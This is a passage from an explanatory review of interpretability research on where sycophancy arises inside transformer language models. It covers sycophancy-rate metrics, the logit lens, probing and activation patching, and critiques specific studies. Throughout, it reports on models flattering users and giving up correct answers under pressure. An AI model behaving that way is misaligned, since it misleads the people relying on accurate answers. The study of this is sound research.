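# Locating the layers and modules responsible for sycophancy in language models

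## Sycophancy, the parts of a transformer, and what "responsible" means

A language model is sycophantic when it shifts its answers towards what the user believes or wants to hear, making them less accurate. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a field that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it, want to know which parts of the model produce sycophancy. If only a few components cause the user's opinion to influence the reply, an engineer could switch them off without affecting unrelated knowledge, such as chemistry. If most of the network is involved, engineers can't fix sycophancy this way.

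Sycophancy drew wide public attention in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Critics had condemned the model for mirroring users' sentiments even when these were inaccurate or harmful, according to *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025).

### What counts as sycophantic agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, use "sycophancy" to mean seeking human approval in unwanted ways, and they measured four forms of it in five AI assistants. In feedback sycophancy, the assistant comments more warmly on a poem or an argument when the user claims to like it. In answer sycophancy, it changes its answer to a factual question after the user mentions a belief about the answer. In "Are you sure?" sycophancy, it gives up a correct answer when the user merely questions it. In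 mimicry, it repeats the user's mistake. For example, an assistant that could name John Donne as the author of "Song" discussed the poem as Sylvia Plath's when the user attributed it to her.

The search for components has mostly dealt with answer sycophancy and "Are you sure?" sycophancy, where a factual question has a right answer to check against. Both are cases of sycophantic agreement, in which the model changes an answer it would otherwise get right to match what the user says or seems to want. In an example from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025), a user writes "I believe 18-12 = 5" and asks for the result. The model, which answers 6 when the user doesn't suggest a different answer, calls the user brilliant and answers 5.

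That reply flatters the user as well as agreeing, and Vennemeyer and colleagues count flattery and agreement separately. "You are brilliant" is sycophantic praise whether the sum is right or wrong. The two often occur apart. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) reports that most of the excessive praise it found exaggerates the quality of the user's work, which doesn't require the model to change its position.

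A model can be right to change its answer. Suppose the correct answer is 6, and the model first says 5 but switches to 6 when the user asks whether it is sure. From outside, this correction looks like a sycophantic reversal, and an evaluator can distinguish the two only by checking the answer key. Genuine agreement, where the user is right and the model confirms it, is even harder to distinguish from sycophantic agreement, because the model's words can be identical in both cases.

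*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) describes benchmarks built from survey questions in philosophy, politics and language research. These questions have no answer key, so a model can drift towards the user's view without giving up a correct answer. This drift is measurable but does not count as an error by the same standard, so it falls outside sycophantic agreement as defined here. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) adds that much agreement is harmless cooperation, and that two models with the same sycophancy score may fail for different reasons. Even on factual matters, Sharma and colleagues call it a "nuanced" question when a model should defer to a user who challenges it.

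### Stated opinion, bare doubt, and the sycophancy rate

Experimenters apply pressure in two main ways. One is a stated opinion, in which the user's message names or describes the answer the user believes. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) puts each four-choice science question to the model twice. The plain run contains the question and its choices. The opinion run adds a sentence that names a wrong choice, such as "I believe the answer is (B)". In the paper's illustration, the right answer is (D), helium, and the model switches to (B), hydrogen, when the user states the opinion. The opinion can also come in a second turn, after the model has answered, and it can describe the choice instead of giving its letter. One version describes hydrogen as the lightest and most abundant element. Even a tentative opinion can have an effect.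 Sharma and colleagues had their users add that they were really not sure, and a wrong suggestion still cut accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

Bare doubt questions the model's answer without proposing another, usually in the words "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In one exchange that Sharma and colleagues print, GPT-4 correctly names China as the largest rice producer of 2020, then apologises and switches to India when challenged this way. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The user claims only that the first answer is wrong, so the model has to produce the wrong replacement itself. When the user states an opinion instead, the prompt contains a specific answer that some component could copy. Chen and colleagues find largely different components at work in the two cases, which is a reason to distinguish them.

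The sycophancy rate measures how often the pressure succeeds. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, define it for bare doubt as

$$\text{sycophancy rate} = \frac{\text{questions answered correctly at first, then incorrectly}}{\text{questions answered correctly at first}}$$

For a stated opinion, the plain run takes the place of the first answer. The denominator does a lot of work. When Genadi and colleagues challenged Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, on the 817 questions of the TruthfulQA benchmark, it went from right to wrong on 21% of them. But it had been right to begin with on only about 52%, so the sycophancy rate was 40.7%. On another 36% of the questions it was wrong before and after, and those have no bearing on whether it gives up what it knows. (On 11% the challenge turned a wrong answer into a right one, which the authors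 count as beneficial.)

Dividing by all questions can reverse a comparison. For example, one model might answer 90 of 100 questions correctly and change 18 of those answers under pressure, while a weaker model answers 30 correctly and changes 15. The stronger model looks slightly more sycophantic over all questions, at 18% against 15%, but much less so over the questions each model first answered correctly, at 20% against 50%.

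Wang and colleagues use a different figure, the share of all questions on which the model picks the wrong option that the user endorsed. It averaged 63.7% over seven models. This is a fair measure of how far answers move towards the user, but it includes questions the models would have missed anyway. A model that chose at random among four options would match the user a quarter of the time without being sycophantic. Usefully, they also count errors that match neither the truth nor the user as a third category, which separates agreement from confusion. This check isn't possible when the user only expresses doubt, because the user hasn't proposed an answer.

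One correct answer doesn't establish that a model knows the answer, since a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore swap the letters of the right choice and each wrong one, then swap the texts, and keep a question only if the model still picks the correct content after each of the six swaps. They also discard every question on which no stated opinion makes the model switch from the right answer to a wrong one. The resulting set suits a study of mechanism, but it can't be used to measure how common sycophancy is, because it includes only questions on which a stated opinion changed the model's answer.

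### One question through a transformer

All these models are transformers, and the helium question passes through them in the same way. The text first becomes a row of tokens, each a word, a piece of a word or a symbol, and the model looks up a vector for each. From then on, every token position has a running vector, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output and from which later layers read. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes one layer's work as

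$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is what the attention heads of that layer add, and $f_i^{l}$ is what its MLP block adds. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that recurs in this literature, has 32 such layers. A component "reads" the stream by multiplying it by a learned matrix, usually after rescaling it, and "writes" to the stream by adding a vector to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that, because components write by adding, what one component writes persists until another cancels it.

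An attention head moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. At each position it computes a set of weights over the tokens so far, takes a weighted sum of information from those tokens, and writes the result to the current position. In the helium question, a head at the end of the prompt could put most of its weight on the "B" in the user's sentence and add a vector that represents B. The heads in a layer work in parallel and their outputs are added together, so one head's contribution can be considered separately and removed while the other heads keep running.

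The MLP block then transforms the vector at each position using only that vector, so it can use the user's letter once an attention head has copied it to that position. It can then, for instance, turn "the user favours B" into a push towards answering B.

The answer forms at the final token. Chen and colleagues end each prompt with a half-finished reply, "I believe the answer is (", so that the next token has to be a letter. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final token's vector into logits, the model's scores for each possible next token before they are converted into probabilities. Sycophancy on this question can then be measured by the difference between the logits of D and B, with a higher logit for B meaning that the model has given in to the user.

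In this design, only attention heads move information between positions. The user's "(B)" comes before the answer, so at least one head must carry the opinion to the final token, directly or by relay. The design alone does not determine which heads do this or how many, and a head that carries the opinion may not add anything to the score of B. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the final vector as a sum, so a component can change a letter's logit directly through what it adds to that sum. It can also act indirectly by changing what later components read, and an early head may decide the outcome entirely in that way.

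### Four meanings of "responsible"

The claim that layer 14 is responsible for sycophancy can have four meanings. It may mean that the information is readable there, so that the activations at layer 14 show which answer the user favours or whether the model is about to give in. It may mean that the layer has influence, so that some change there changes the answer. A stronger claim is that the layer is sufficient, so that copying its state from the opinion run into a plain run produces the sycophantic answer with nothing else altered. Or it may mean that the layer is necessary, so that the model stops giving in when the layer's contribution is removed. These claims need different experiments, and the four standard tools do not all test the same ones.

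Probing trains a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict a label such as "gives way" from the activations of one component. High accuracy is evidence only that the label can be read from those activations, because the probe can pick up information that no later component uses. For this reason, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) classes probing as a correlational method.

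Steering adds a multiple of a vector, called a direction, to the activations while the model runs. The direction is taken to represent a property such as truth or agreement. Steering can provide evidence that a location in the model influences the answer, but a large enough addition can change the answer even at a location that plays no part in producing it without steering. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* notes an earlier experiment on Llama 2 in which subtracting a sycophancy vector reduced sycophancy, as intended, but adding it also reduced sycophancy.

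Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another and measures how the output changes. Placing an opinion-run activation in the plain run tests whether a component is sufficient for the sycophantic answer, and placing a plain-run activation in the opinion run tests whether it is necessary.

Ablation replaces a component's output with zero or with its average over many prompts. If sycophancy then falls, that is evidence that the component is necessary for it, provided the model still answers plain questions as well as before. Otherwise, the ablation may only have damaged the model's ability to answer.

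Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching finds only components that handle the difference between the two prompts, and that the two directions of patching are not symmetric. A hypothetical case with two redundant heads illustrates the second point.

Suppose that in the plain run D has a logit of 5 and B a logit of 3. In the opinion run, heads 1 and 2 each copy the user's letter, B, to the final token. A later MLP block adds 4 to B's logit if it receives at least one copy, and a second copy has no further effect, so B's logit rises to 7 and B wins. Head 3 also copies the letter, but into directions of the residual stream that no later component reads. Head 4 writes into directions that the MLP block reads, but its output carries no information about the opinion.

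| Part of the invented model | Opinion readable | Some change there changes the answer | Sufficient alone | Necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Head 2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Heads 1 and 2 together | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Head 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| Head 4 | no | yes | no | no |
| MLP block | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Ablating one head at a time in the opinion run identifies no head, because heads 1 and 2 both deliver the letter and B stays at 7 when either is removed. Concluding that no head is responsible would be wrong. Patching each head's output from the opinion run into the plain run identifies heads 1 and 2, since either lifts B to 7. Probing identifies head 3 as well but doesn't reveal that it is idle, and steering makes head 4 look important. Every test identifies the MLP block, but it may do the same for any letter that a head delivers,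 in which case describing it as the location of sycophancy would be misleading.

Either head alone can produce the sycophantic answer, which is an OR relation, but restoring the correct answer requires silencing both, which is an AND relation. Both descriptions apply to the same circuit, so a phrase like "sufficient to restore the behaviour" is unclear unless the reader knows whether the behaviour is the agreement or the correct answer. "Sufficient" also depends on the rest of the model, which still runs during patching. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, a patched activation already includes the effects of every earlier component that fed into it.

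Real models show something like this redundancy. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence in which John gives a bottle of milk to someone, where the right continuation is Mary. It identified a group of heads that copy the name into the answer. Knocking them all out at once shrank the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names by only 5%, because other heads took over. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes the same pattern between whole attention layers. The compensation is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 70% from that work, so removing a part still has a visible effect, but the part looks less important than it is.

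It is less clear how worried to be about redundancy. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares the problem to two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. If either rock is taken away, the bottle still breaks, so neither passes the test of necessity. He distinguishes this from a backup that acts only when the main cause fails, which researchers had observed in language models. When he wrote, no one had found truly simultaneous redundancy, as in the invented heads 1 and 2, in a large model. He thought it more common for parallel causes to add up, in which case each remains detectable. He recommends injecting activations as well as removing them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) instead removes the known components first and then looks for parts that have become important in their absence. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) disputes part of this picture.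 It attributes some apparent repair to heads that already push against others in the intact model, rather than to a backup that activates only after a removal. Removing one side of that opposition changes the other.

Mueller also points out that separate causal findings can't always be joined into one story. An early head can change a later head, and the later head can change the answer, without the early head being a cause of the answer. For example, if a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but nobody would say that the boulder saved the hiker's life. To show that a head which picks up the user's opinion is responsible for the wrong letter at the end, an experimenter has to intervene on that head and check whether the letter changes.

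## Reading the preferred answer at each layer

Before changing anything inside a model, an experimenter can run it on the helium question and check which answer scores higher after each layer. The usual tool is the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the vectors that leave earlier layers. Much of its appeal is that it needs no training. Three groups have used it on sycophantic agreement, and all found that the user's wrong answer becomes readable only in the second half of the network.

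### The logit lens, step by step

After layer $l$ the residual stream at the prompt's final token holds a vector $h_l$. The experimenter applies the model's final normalisation, which rescales the vector, and then the unembedding matrix $W_U$. A softmax turns the resulting logits into probabilities:

$$p_l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(h_l)\big)$$

At the last layer, this is the model's real output. For earlier layers, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows that the real output comes from $h_l$ plus everything the later layers add, and that the lens formula sets those additions to zero. A reading at layer 14 is therefore the answer the model would give if every later layer added nothing.

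To study sycophancy, researchers keep only the logits of the four answer letters. Chen and colleagues apply a softmax to these four alone, so that an undecided model gives each letter 25%. Wang and colleagues instead compute a Decision Score for each letter $x$:

$$DS(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\min}}{l_{\max} - l_{\min} + \epsilon}$$

Here $l_{\min}$ and $l_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest of the four logits, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The two measures can make the same layer look very different. In the invented example below, D is correct and the user favours B.

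| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits at an early layer | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| Decision Score | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Restricted softmax | 23.8% | 25.7% | 24.2% | 26.3% |
| Logits at a late layer | 1 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Decision Score | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Restricted softmax | 0.5% | 26.4% | 1.3% | 71.8% |

At the early layer the four logits are almost tied, but the Decision Score still spreads them over the full range from 0 to 1 because it divides by the gap between the highest and the lowest. The gaps at the late layer are fifty times as large, yet the scores are the same. Averaging over many questions helps where the order of the letters is random, since the correct and the wrong answer then both average out near the middle. It doesn't help when an answer has a tiny lead on every question, because that answer gets the same score as one with a large lead.

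The restricted softmax doesn't show whether the lens ranks an unrelated word far above all four letters at a given layer, because the four percentages add up to 100 either way.

### Where a wrong opinion becomes visible

Wang and colleagues tested seven open-weight models of similar size on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects. Before each question, the prompt gave the user's opinion that one of the three wrong choices, picked at random, was correct. The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% across models.

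The lens was then applied to two of the seven models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the scores of the correct answer and the user's answer stay close together over the first ten layers, whether or not the user states an opinion. Around layers 16 to 19, the correct answer pulls ahead if the user has stated no opinion, and the user's answer pulls ahead if the user has stated one. The turning point is at about layer 19, compared with layer 22 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

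Chen and colleagues replicated this with the restricted softmax, which makes the early layers easier to interpret. In Llama, every letter's probability stays near 25% up to layer 16 in both runs. Then the probability climbs steeply for the correct letter in the plain run and for the user's letter in the opinion run. Chen and colleagues call layer 16, the last layer before the answer becomes readable, the critical layer. Wang and colleagues use the same name for the layer where the two runs differ most. In the plain run, the correct letter first passes 40% at layer 17 in Llama, layer 18 in Mistral-7B and layer 28 in Gemma-2-9B.

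Those last figures come from runs with no opinion in them. The sycophantic answer therefore appears at the same layer as any other answer, and the lens shows where Llama writes its letter, right or wrong. Studies of other tasks fit this reading. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) traced how models answer ordinary multiple-choice questions and found that a small set of components first selects a letter and then promotes it. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, examined Llama-3 with and without a persuasive passage in the prompt. The final token held little information about the four options until an attention head in layer 17 wrote one of them. That option was the correct one without the passage and the one the passage supported when persuasion succeeded.

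Wang and colleagues also measured how far apart the plain run and the opinion run are at each layer. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two lens readings, $P$ for the plain run and $Q$ for the opinion run:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence between the two distributions is zero when they agree. In their models it stays negligible through the middle layers and rises sharply only near the end, after the Decision Score has already shifted. They infer that the preference for an answer changes first, and that a deeper realignment of the model's representations then consolidates the change.

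The delay can occur without a second stage. Suppose only B and D matter, and at some middle layer D leads B by 0.1 in the plain run while B leads D by 0.1 in the opinion run. The KL divergence is then about 0.005. If later layers only enlarge both leads to 5, the divergence rises to about 4.9, roughly a thousand times as much. The Decision Score shows a complete reversal at both layers. So a single change can affect the Decision Score as soon as the order flips, but produce a large KL divergence only in later layers, once the gap is wide. The Qwen models also fit the two-stage account poorly, because their two distributions become more similar again in the final layers while the answers still differ.

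The reported depth of the peak is also inconsistent. Wang and colleagues put it at around layer 23 of Llama-3.1-8B when they describe the delay, but at layer 32 when they choose a layer for a patching test. In a separate comparison on the same model, the divergence is negligible until about layer 24 and highest in the final layer, which fits layer 32 better. Layer 32 is the model's last layer, where the vector is about to become the output, so a peak there is weak evidence of where the change began.

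### Claimed expertise

In some prompts, Wang and colleagues also had the user introduce the opinion by claiming to be a beginner, an intermediate or an advanced student of a subject, such as a "rookie" in psychology or an "authority" in computational linguistics. They report that this changed agreement by no more than 4.4 percentage points in any model, but their detailed results show a slightly larger change for Pythia, from 51.3% with beginners to 58.5% with advanced users. The direction of the change also differed between models, as Llama agreed slightly less with advanced users (45.8%) than with beginners (48.7%).

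Grammatical person mattered more. All seven models agreed less often when the prompt attributed the opinion to someone else ("they believe") than when the user said "I believe". Wang and colleagues give the average difference as 13.6%, but the rates they list for each model and level give about 16 points. Those rates also show an effect of expertise that their summary omits. In the third person, agreement rose from 23.9% for a beginner to 35.3% for an advanced source in Llama, and from 23.5% to 34.1% in Qwen. It also rose, by smaller amounts, in the other two instruction-tuned models, Mistral and OLMoE, but fell in Falcon, which has no instruction tuning.

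The paper argues that the first-person result is flat because models do not encode the user's expertise at all. It applies principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to hidden states from layer 32 of Llama. The three expertise levels overlapped. The average vectors of the intermediate and advanced prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.997, where 1 means the same direction. Prompts with an opinion and no self-introduction formed a separate cluster, with similarities between −0.955 and −0.998 to the other three.

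This is weak evidence that information about expertise is absent. PCA subtracts the overall mean first, so the averages of four equally large groups must sum to zero. If three of them lie close together, the fourth has to point the opposite way, with a similarity near −1, however small the actual distance between it and the others. The opinion-only prompts also lack the introductory sentence that the other three groups share, and that difference may well dominate the directions PCA keeps. Expertise could still be readable in a direction PCA discards.

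A medical experiment contradicts the general claim. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) gave three models questions from a United States medical licensing exam. After the answer choices, they added a hint that a certain person "thinks the answer is B", always naming a wrong letter. The person was a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician, and the wrong letter was the same for all four. Accuracy fell further with each step up in rank, reaching 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B with the physician's hint. Joswin and colleagues describe these as scores on questions the models first got right, yet put the baseline at roughly 60%, so the denominator is unclear. In Gemma, the resident's hint changed 291 answers, the third-year student's 117 and the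 first-year student's 68.

These prompts differed only in the job title, yet the answers differed. The title must therefore have affected the computation at the final token in some way, so these models encode authority at least some of the time.

Joswin and colleagues offer three reasons why their results differ from those of Wang and colleagues. First, a physician is a recognised institutional role, whereas Wang and colleagues' phrase "able to work independently on common tasks" only describes competence. Second, Joswin and colleagues matched their personas to the subject of the questions, while by their reading Wang and colleagues assigned fields at random. Third, their hints were in the third person, which a model may treat differently from a user's claims about themselves. Wang and colleagues' third-person results support this last explanation, because expertise raised agreement in the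 instruction-tuned models.

The two experiments also put the opinion in different places, before the question in one and after it in the other. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) found that moving an authority's wrong claim from the start of the prompt to the end increased sycophancy in all five models it tested, by 2.6 to 9.9 points. That could explain some of the difference in overall agreement, but it doesn't obviously explain why rank matters in one experiment and hardly at all in the other. Neither team varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't known which has the largest effect.

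The medical experiment agrees closely with the others on depth. Joswin and colleagues looked for the first layer from which the probability of the physician's letter stays at least 0.05 above that of the correct letter, and found layer 17 in Llama, 28 in Gemma and 29 in Qwen3. Chen and colleagues saw plain answers become readable at the same layers in Llama and Gemma, using different questions and a different prompt. Before the layer that Joswin and colleagues found in each model, the readings for all four personas stay close to those without a hint. After it, the persona's rank affects how strongly the hinted letter rises.

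### Does the correct answer form first?

One possible explanation for sycophancy is that the model works out the right answer and later layers override it. This has a precedent in another kind of imitation. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task with systematically wrong labels, followed by a new case to classify. If the task was to classify film reviews, the examples might label positive reviews "Negative" and negative ones "Positive".

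Halawi and colleagues applied the logit lens to eleven models. Accuracy with true and with false examples was similar in the early layers and then diverged. In GPT-J, the split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. Accuracy with false examples declined after that, so the model's intermediate answers were better than its final ones, an effect they call overthinking. When they zeroed every layer of GPT-J after layer 16, average accuracy with false examples rose from 37.4% to 47.7%, recovering a little over a third of the accuracy lost to the false examples. Accuracy with true examples dropped only from 65.5% to 64.0%.

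Zeroing only the late attention heads worked almost as well, at 47.6%, while zeroing only the late MLP blocks gave 38.0%. That fits a mechanism in which late heads copy the false labels from earlier in the prompt. The benefit was much smaller in GPT2-XL, which improved from 42.0% to 44.6%, and in GPT-NeoX, which improved from 45.2% to 46.1%.

In sycophantic agreement, by contrast, the lens shows no early lead for the correct letter. In Chen and colleagues' readings, all four letters start near chance, and the user's letter is the first to rise. Wang and colleagues observe the same thing in Llama, where the opinion run never develops a strong preference for the correct answer, although they later describe sycophancy as an override of learned knowledge. Stopping Llama at layer 16 would produce a nearly random letter, whereas stopping GPT-J early improved its answers.

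The lens results support only the claim that the correct letter does not become readable at the final token before the user's letter does. The model may still have worked out the answer earlier. When Halawi and colleagues replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", the intermediate layers did no better than chance. A model can use the natural link between "Positive" and a cheerful review early, but a letter has a meaning only within the prompt. Multiple-choice questions differ somewhat because they spell out what each letter stands for, but Llama still has to match "helium" to "D" before the letter can show up, and it may have settled on helium well before that. Lens readings on free-form questions, where the answer is itself a word, would better test whether the knowledge appears first.

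Joswin and colleagues go further and argue that the physician's hint erases the correct answer from the model. They trained linear and non-linear probes to predict the correct letter from the residual stream in runs without a hint, then applied them to runs with one. Probe accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% after layer 28 on the questions where Gemma switched to the physician's answer, but the probes kept working on the questions where it resisted.

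An accuracy of 5% is far below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests an explanation other than erasure. The model first answered all the switched questions correctly, so without a hint, the correct letter and the letter it was about to output were the same. A probe can score well on those runs by reading the output letter. Once the hint changes the output, such a probe will be wrong almost every time, even if the correct answer is still fully present elsewhere in the same vector. A non-linear probe doesn't help, because it is trained on the same ambiguous examples. A test for erasure would need a new probe, trained to predict the correct letter from the hinted runs.

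One of the paper's examples is also evidence against erasure. Gemma was asked to reason in steps about a diabetic patient's urine, with a physician's wrong hint in the prompt. It still worked out that bicarbonate would be low, but then chose the option in which bicarbonate is high. At least in this case, the model kept the medical knowledge but failed to choose the answer that matched its reasoning.

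Joswin and colleagues also tried to transfer the effect of the hint. For each question, they subtracted the final token's vector without a hint from its vector with the physician's hint, at the layer where the hinted letter takes over. Adding this difference back to the run without a hint produced the wrong answer in 63% to 82% of cases. The sum is the vector from the hinted run, so this is activation patching. Adding the average difference over all questions changed at most 7% of answers, no better than a random vector, and they conclude that there is no general direction for trusting authority. But the hints name different letters on different questions. At that layer, much of each difference probably points "towards B, away from D" on one question and "towards A, away from C" on the next, which would cancel in the average. A general direction, if there is one, would be easier to find in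 earlier layers, before the letters appear.

### What the lens cannot show

Some failures of the logit lens are technical. It assumes that an intermediate layer represents tokens in the same way as the last layer, and this is only roughly true. Belrose and colleagues found that the lens gives poor readings in several model families. In BLOOM and the small OPT-125M, its top guess in more than half of the layers was often the token the model had just read. They propose a tuned lens, which first applies a correction learned for each layer:

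$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

The matrix $A_l$ and the vector $b_l$ are trained to make the reading match the model's final output as closely as possible. This considerably reduced the errors in the models tested.

The three sycophancy studies all used the uncorrected lens, and a tuned lens might reveal the letters before layer 17. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) switched to a tuned lens in a study of yes-or-no questions and found no significant change in its results, but this was an exploratory check with a single random seed. The patching experiments of Chen and colleagues are better evidence, since they don't depend on the lens and also place the start of answer retrieval at layer 17.

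Even a perfect correction would not remove the more important limit, which is that a low lens reading doesn't show that the information is absent. The information may be there in a form that doesn't yet correspond to any output token. Halawi and colleagues point out that a high reading is more informative than a successful probe, because it shows that the answer lies along a direction from which the model itself produces its output.

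A toy residual stream with three coordinates shows how this happens. The output matrix takes the logit of B from the first coordinate and the logit of D from the second, and ignores the third. At layer 12, an attention head writes (0, 0, 3), where the third coordinate represents "the user prefers the second option". Both letters still have a logit of 0, so the lens shows an even split. At layer 17, another component reads the third coordinate and adds (3, 0, 0). The probability of B jumps to 95%, so the opinion appears to arrive at layer 17 when viewed through the lens.

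Information can also be stored at other token positions. Sun and colleagues found that the tokens of the four answer options already carry distinct codes for the options before the head in layer 17 copies one of them to the final token. A lens applied only at the final token misses those codes. It would also miss a signal that the user's claim is false, unless that signal had already changed the score of a letter. In Llama, patching shows that the user's opinion affects the final token from around layer 12, about five layers before any letter is readable.

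## Patching whole layers between prompts

Activation patching can detect an opinion that the logit lens misses, because it measures the effect on the answer regardless of how a layer stores the information. The simplest version replaces the whole residual stream at the final token, one layer at a time.

### The procedure and its two directions

For the helium question, where D is correct and the user favours B, the experimenter does the following:

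1. Run the model on the plain prompt. Store the vector that leaves each layer at the final token, and record the logits of D and B.
2. Run the model on the opinion prompt and record the same two logits.
3. Run the opinion prompt again. At the end of layer $l$, overwrite the final token's vector with the one stored from layer $l$ of the plain run, then let the remaining layers finish.
4. Compare the logits of D and B with those of the two unpatched runs.
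5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every layer and every question.

This version patches from the plain run into the opinion run, which tests whether the state at layer $l$ is necessary for the sycophantic answer. Heimersheim and Nanda call this direction denoising and describe it as a test of what is sufficient to restore the correct answer. They call the opposite direction noising.

The test depends on patching only the final token position. If the two prompts had equal length and the vectors at every position were replaced, the rest of the run would repeat the source run, whichever layer was patched. When only the final token is patched, later attention heads can still read the user's sentence at its own position and copy the opinion again. A patch at layer 3 should therefore have little effect, because the heads that copy the opinion to the final token have yet to run. Patching begins to work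 at the depth where information about the opinion has reached the final token and later layers don't copy it there again. A patch after the last layer always gives full recovery, because no heads remain to read the user's sentence, so the evidence is the layer where the recovery curve starts to rise.

### The normalised logit difference

Chen and colleagues measure recovery with the gap between two logits, $\Delta = \text{logit}(a_{\text{plain}}) - \text{logit}(a_{\text{target}})$. Here $a_{\text{plain}}$ is the letter the model gives in the plain run, and $a_{\text{target}}$ is the letter it gives in the run that receives the patch. They then put this gap on a scale set by the two unpatched runs:

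$$\bar{\Delta}(l) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}(l) - \Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}$$

A value of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the plain run's preference. Suppose D leads B by 4 in the plain run, B leads D by 3 in the opinion run, and D leads by 0.5 after the patch. The score is then

$$\frac{0.5 - (-3)}{4 - (-3)} = \frac{3.5}{7} = 0.5$$

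The patch has undone half of the opinion's effect, and the model answers D. On another question, the plain gap might be +1 and the opinion gap −5. Undoing half of the effect there still leaves B ahead by 2, so the model still agrees with the user. An average score of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that half of the answers changed back.

The score becomes unstable when the opinion barely changes the gap. With a plain gap of 4, an opinion gap of 3.9 and a patched gap of 4.1, the score is 2. Chen and colleagues avoid this by keeping only questions on which the opinion reverses the order of the two letters.

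A patch can also get a high score by damaging the model. If the model can no longer distinguish the choices and gives all four letters equal logits, the gap becomes 0. In the first invented case that counts as 3/7, or 43% recovery, although the patch has not restored the knowledge that helium is right. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the separate logits for this reason. A patch that restores the answer should raise the logit for D as well as lower the logit for B.

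### A patch at the end of the network

Wang and colleagues patched a single layer in each of two models, the layer where the output distributions of the plain and opinion runs differ most. This was layer 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and layer 27 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Inserting the plain state into opinion runs lowered sycophancy (by 36% in Llama), and the reverse patch raised it (to 47% in Llama). They conclude that representations in late layers cause sycophancy.

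Testing both directions is good practice, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes, since success in one direction doesn't establish necessity. But Wang and colleagues patch too deep in the model. Layer 32 is Llama's last, so copying its state at the final token copies the answer. The same test would appear to succeed between any two prompts with different answers, such as a question about helium and a question about iron, even if neither included a user's opinion.

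The reported figures are about what such a copy would produce. The induced rate of 47% is roughly the rate at which Llama agreed with users who stated an opinion and claimed some level of expertise. If the 36% reduction is in percentage points, about 11% remains. A model that gets two thirds of the questions right and spreads its mistakes evenly over the three wrong letters would match a randomly chosen wrong letter 11% of the time without any sycophancy.

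Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so a patch at layer 27 leaves one layer to run and tests very little. It can show that late states cause the answer, but that follows from the design of a transformer and needs no experiment. Wang and colleagues also make a larger claim, that deeper layers override what the model has learned, and testing it requires comparing patches at different depths. If the override happens in deep layers, a patch should work after those layers but not before them.

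Joswin and colleagues come closer with vector additions, which amount to patching. In Llama, they added the vectors at layer 17, with almost half the network still to run. Most answers switched to the hinted letter even though the later layers could still attend to a prompt without any hint, so most of the hint's influence had reached the final token by that depth. But the hinted letter was already readable there, so this experiment can't separate the arrival of the opinion from the choice of an answer either.

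### The label-swap control

The plain run and the opinion run end in different letters, and only the opinion run contains an opinion. A patch that restores D might work by removing the opinion or by copying over an already computed D from the plain run. Chen and colleagues distinguish these possibilities with a third prompt, in which the letter changes but nobody states an opinion.

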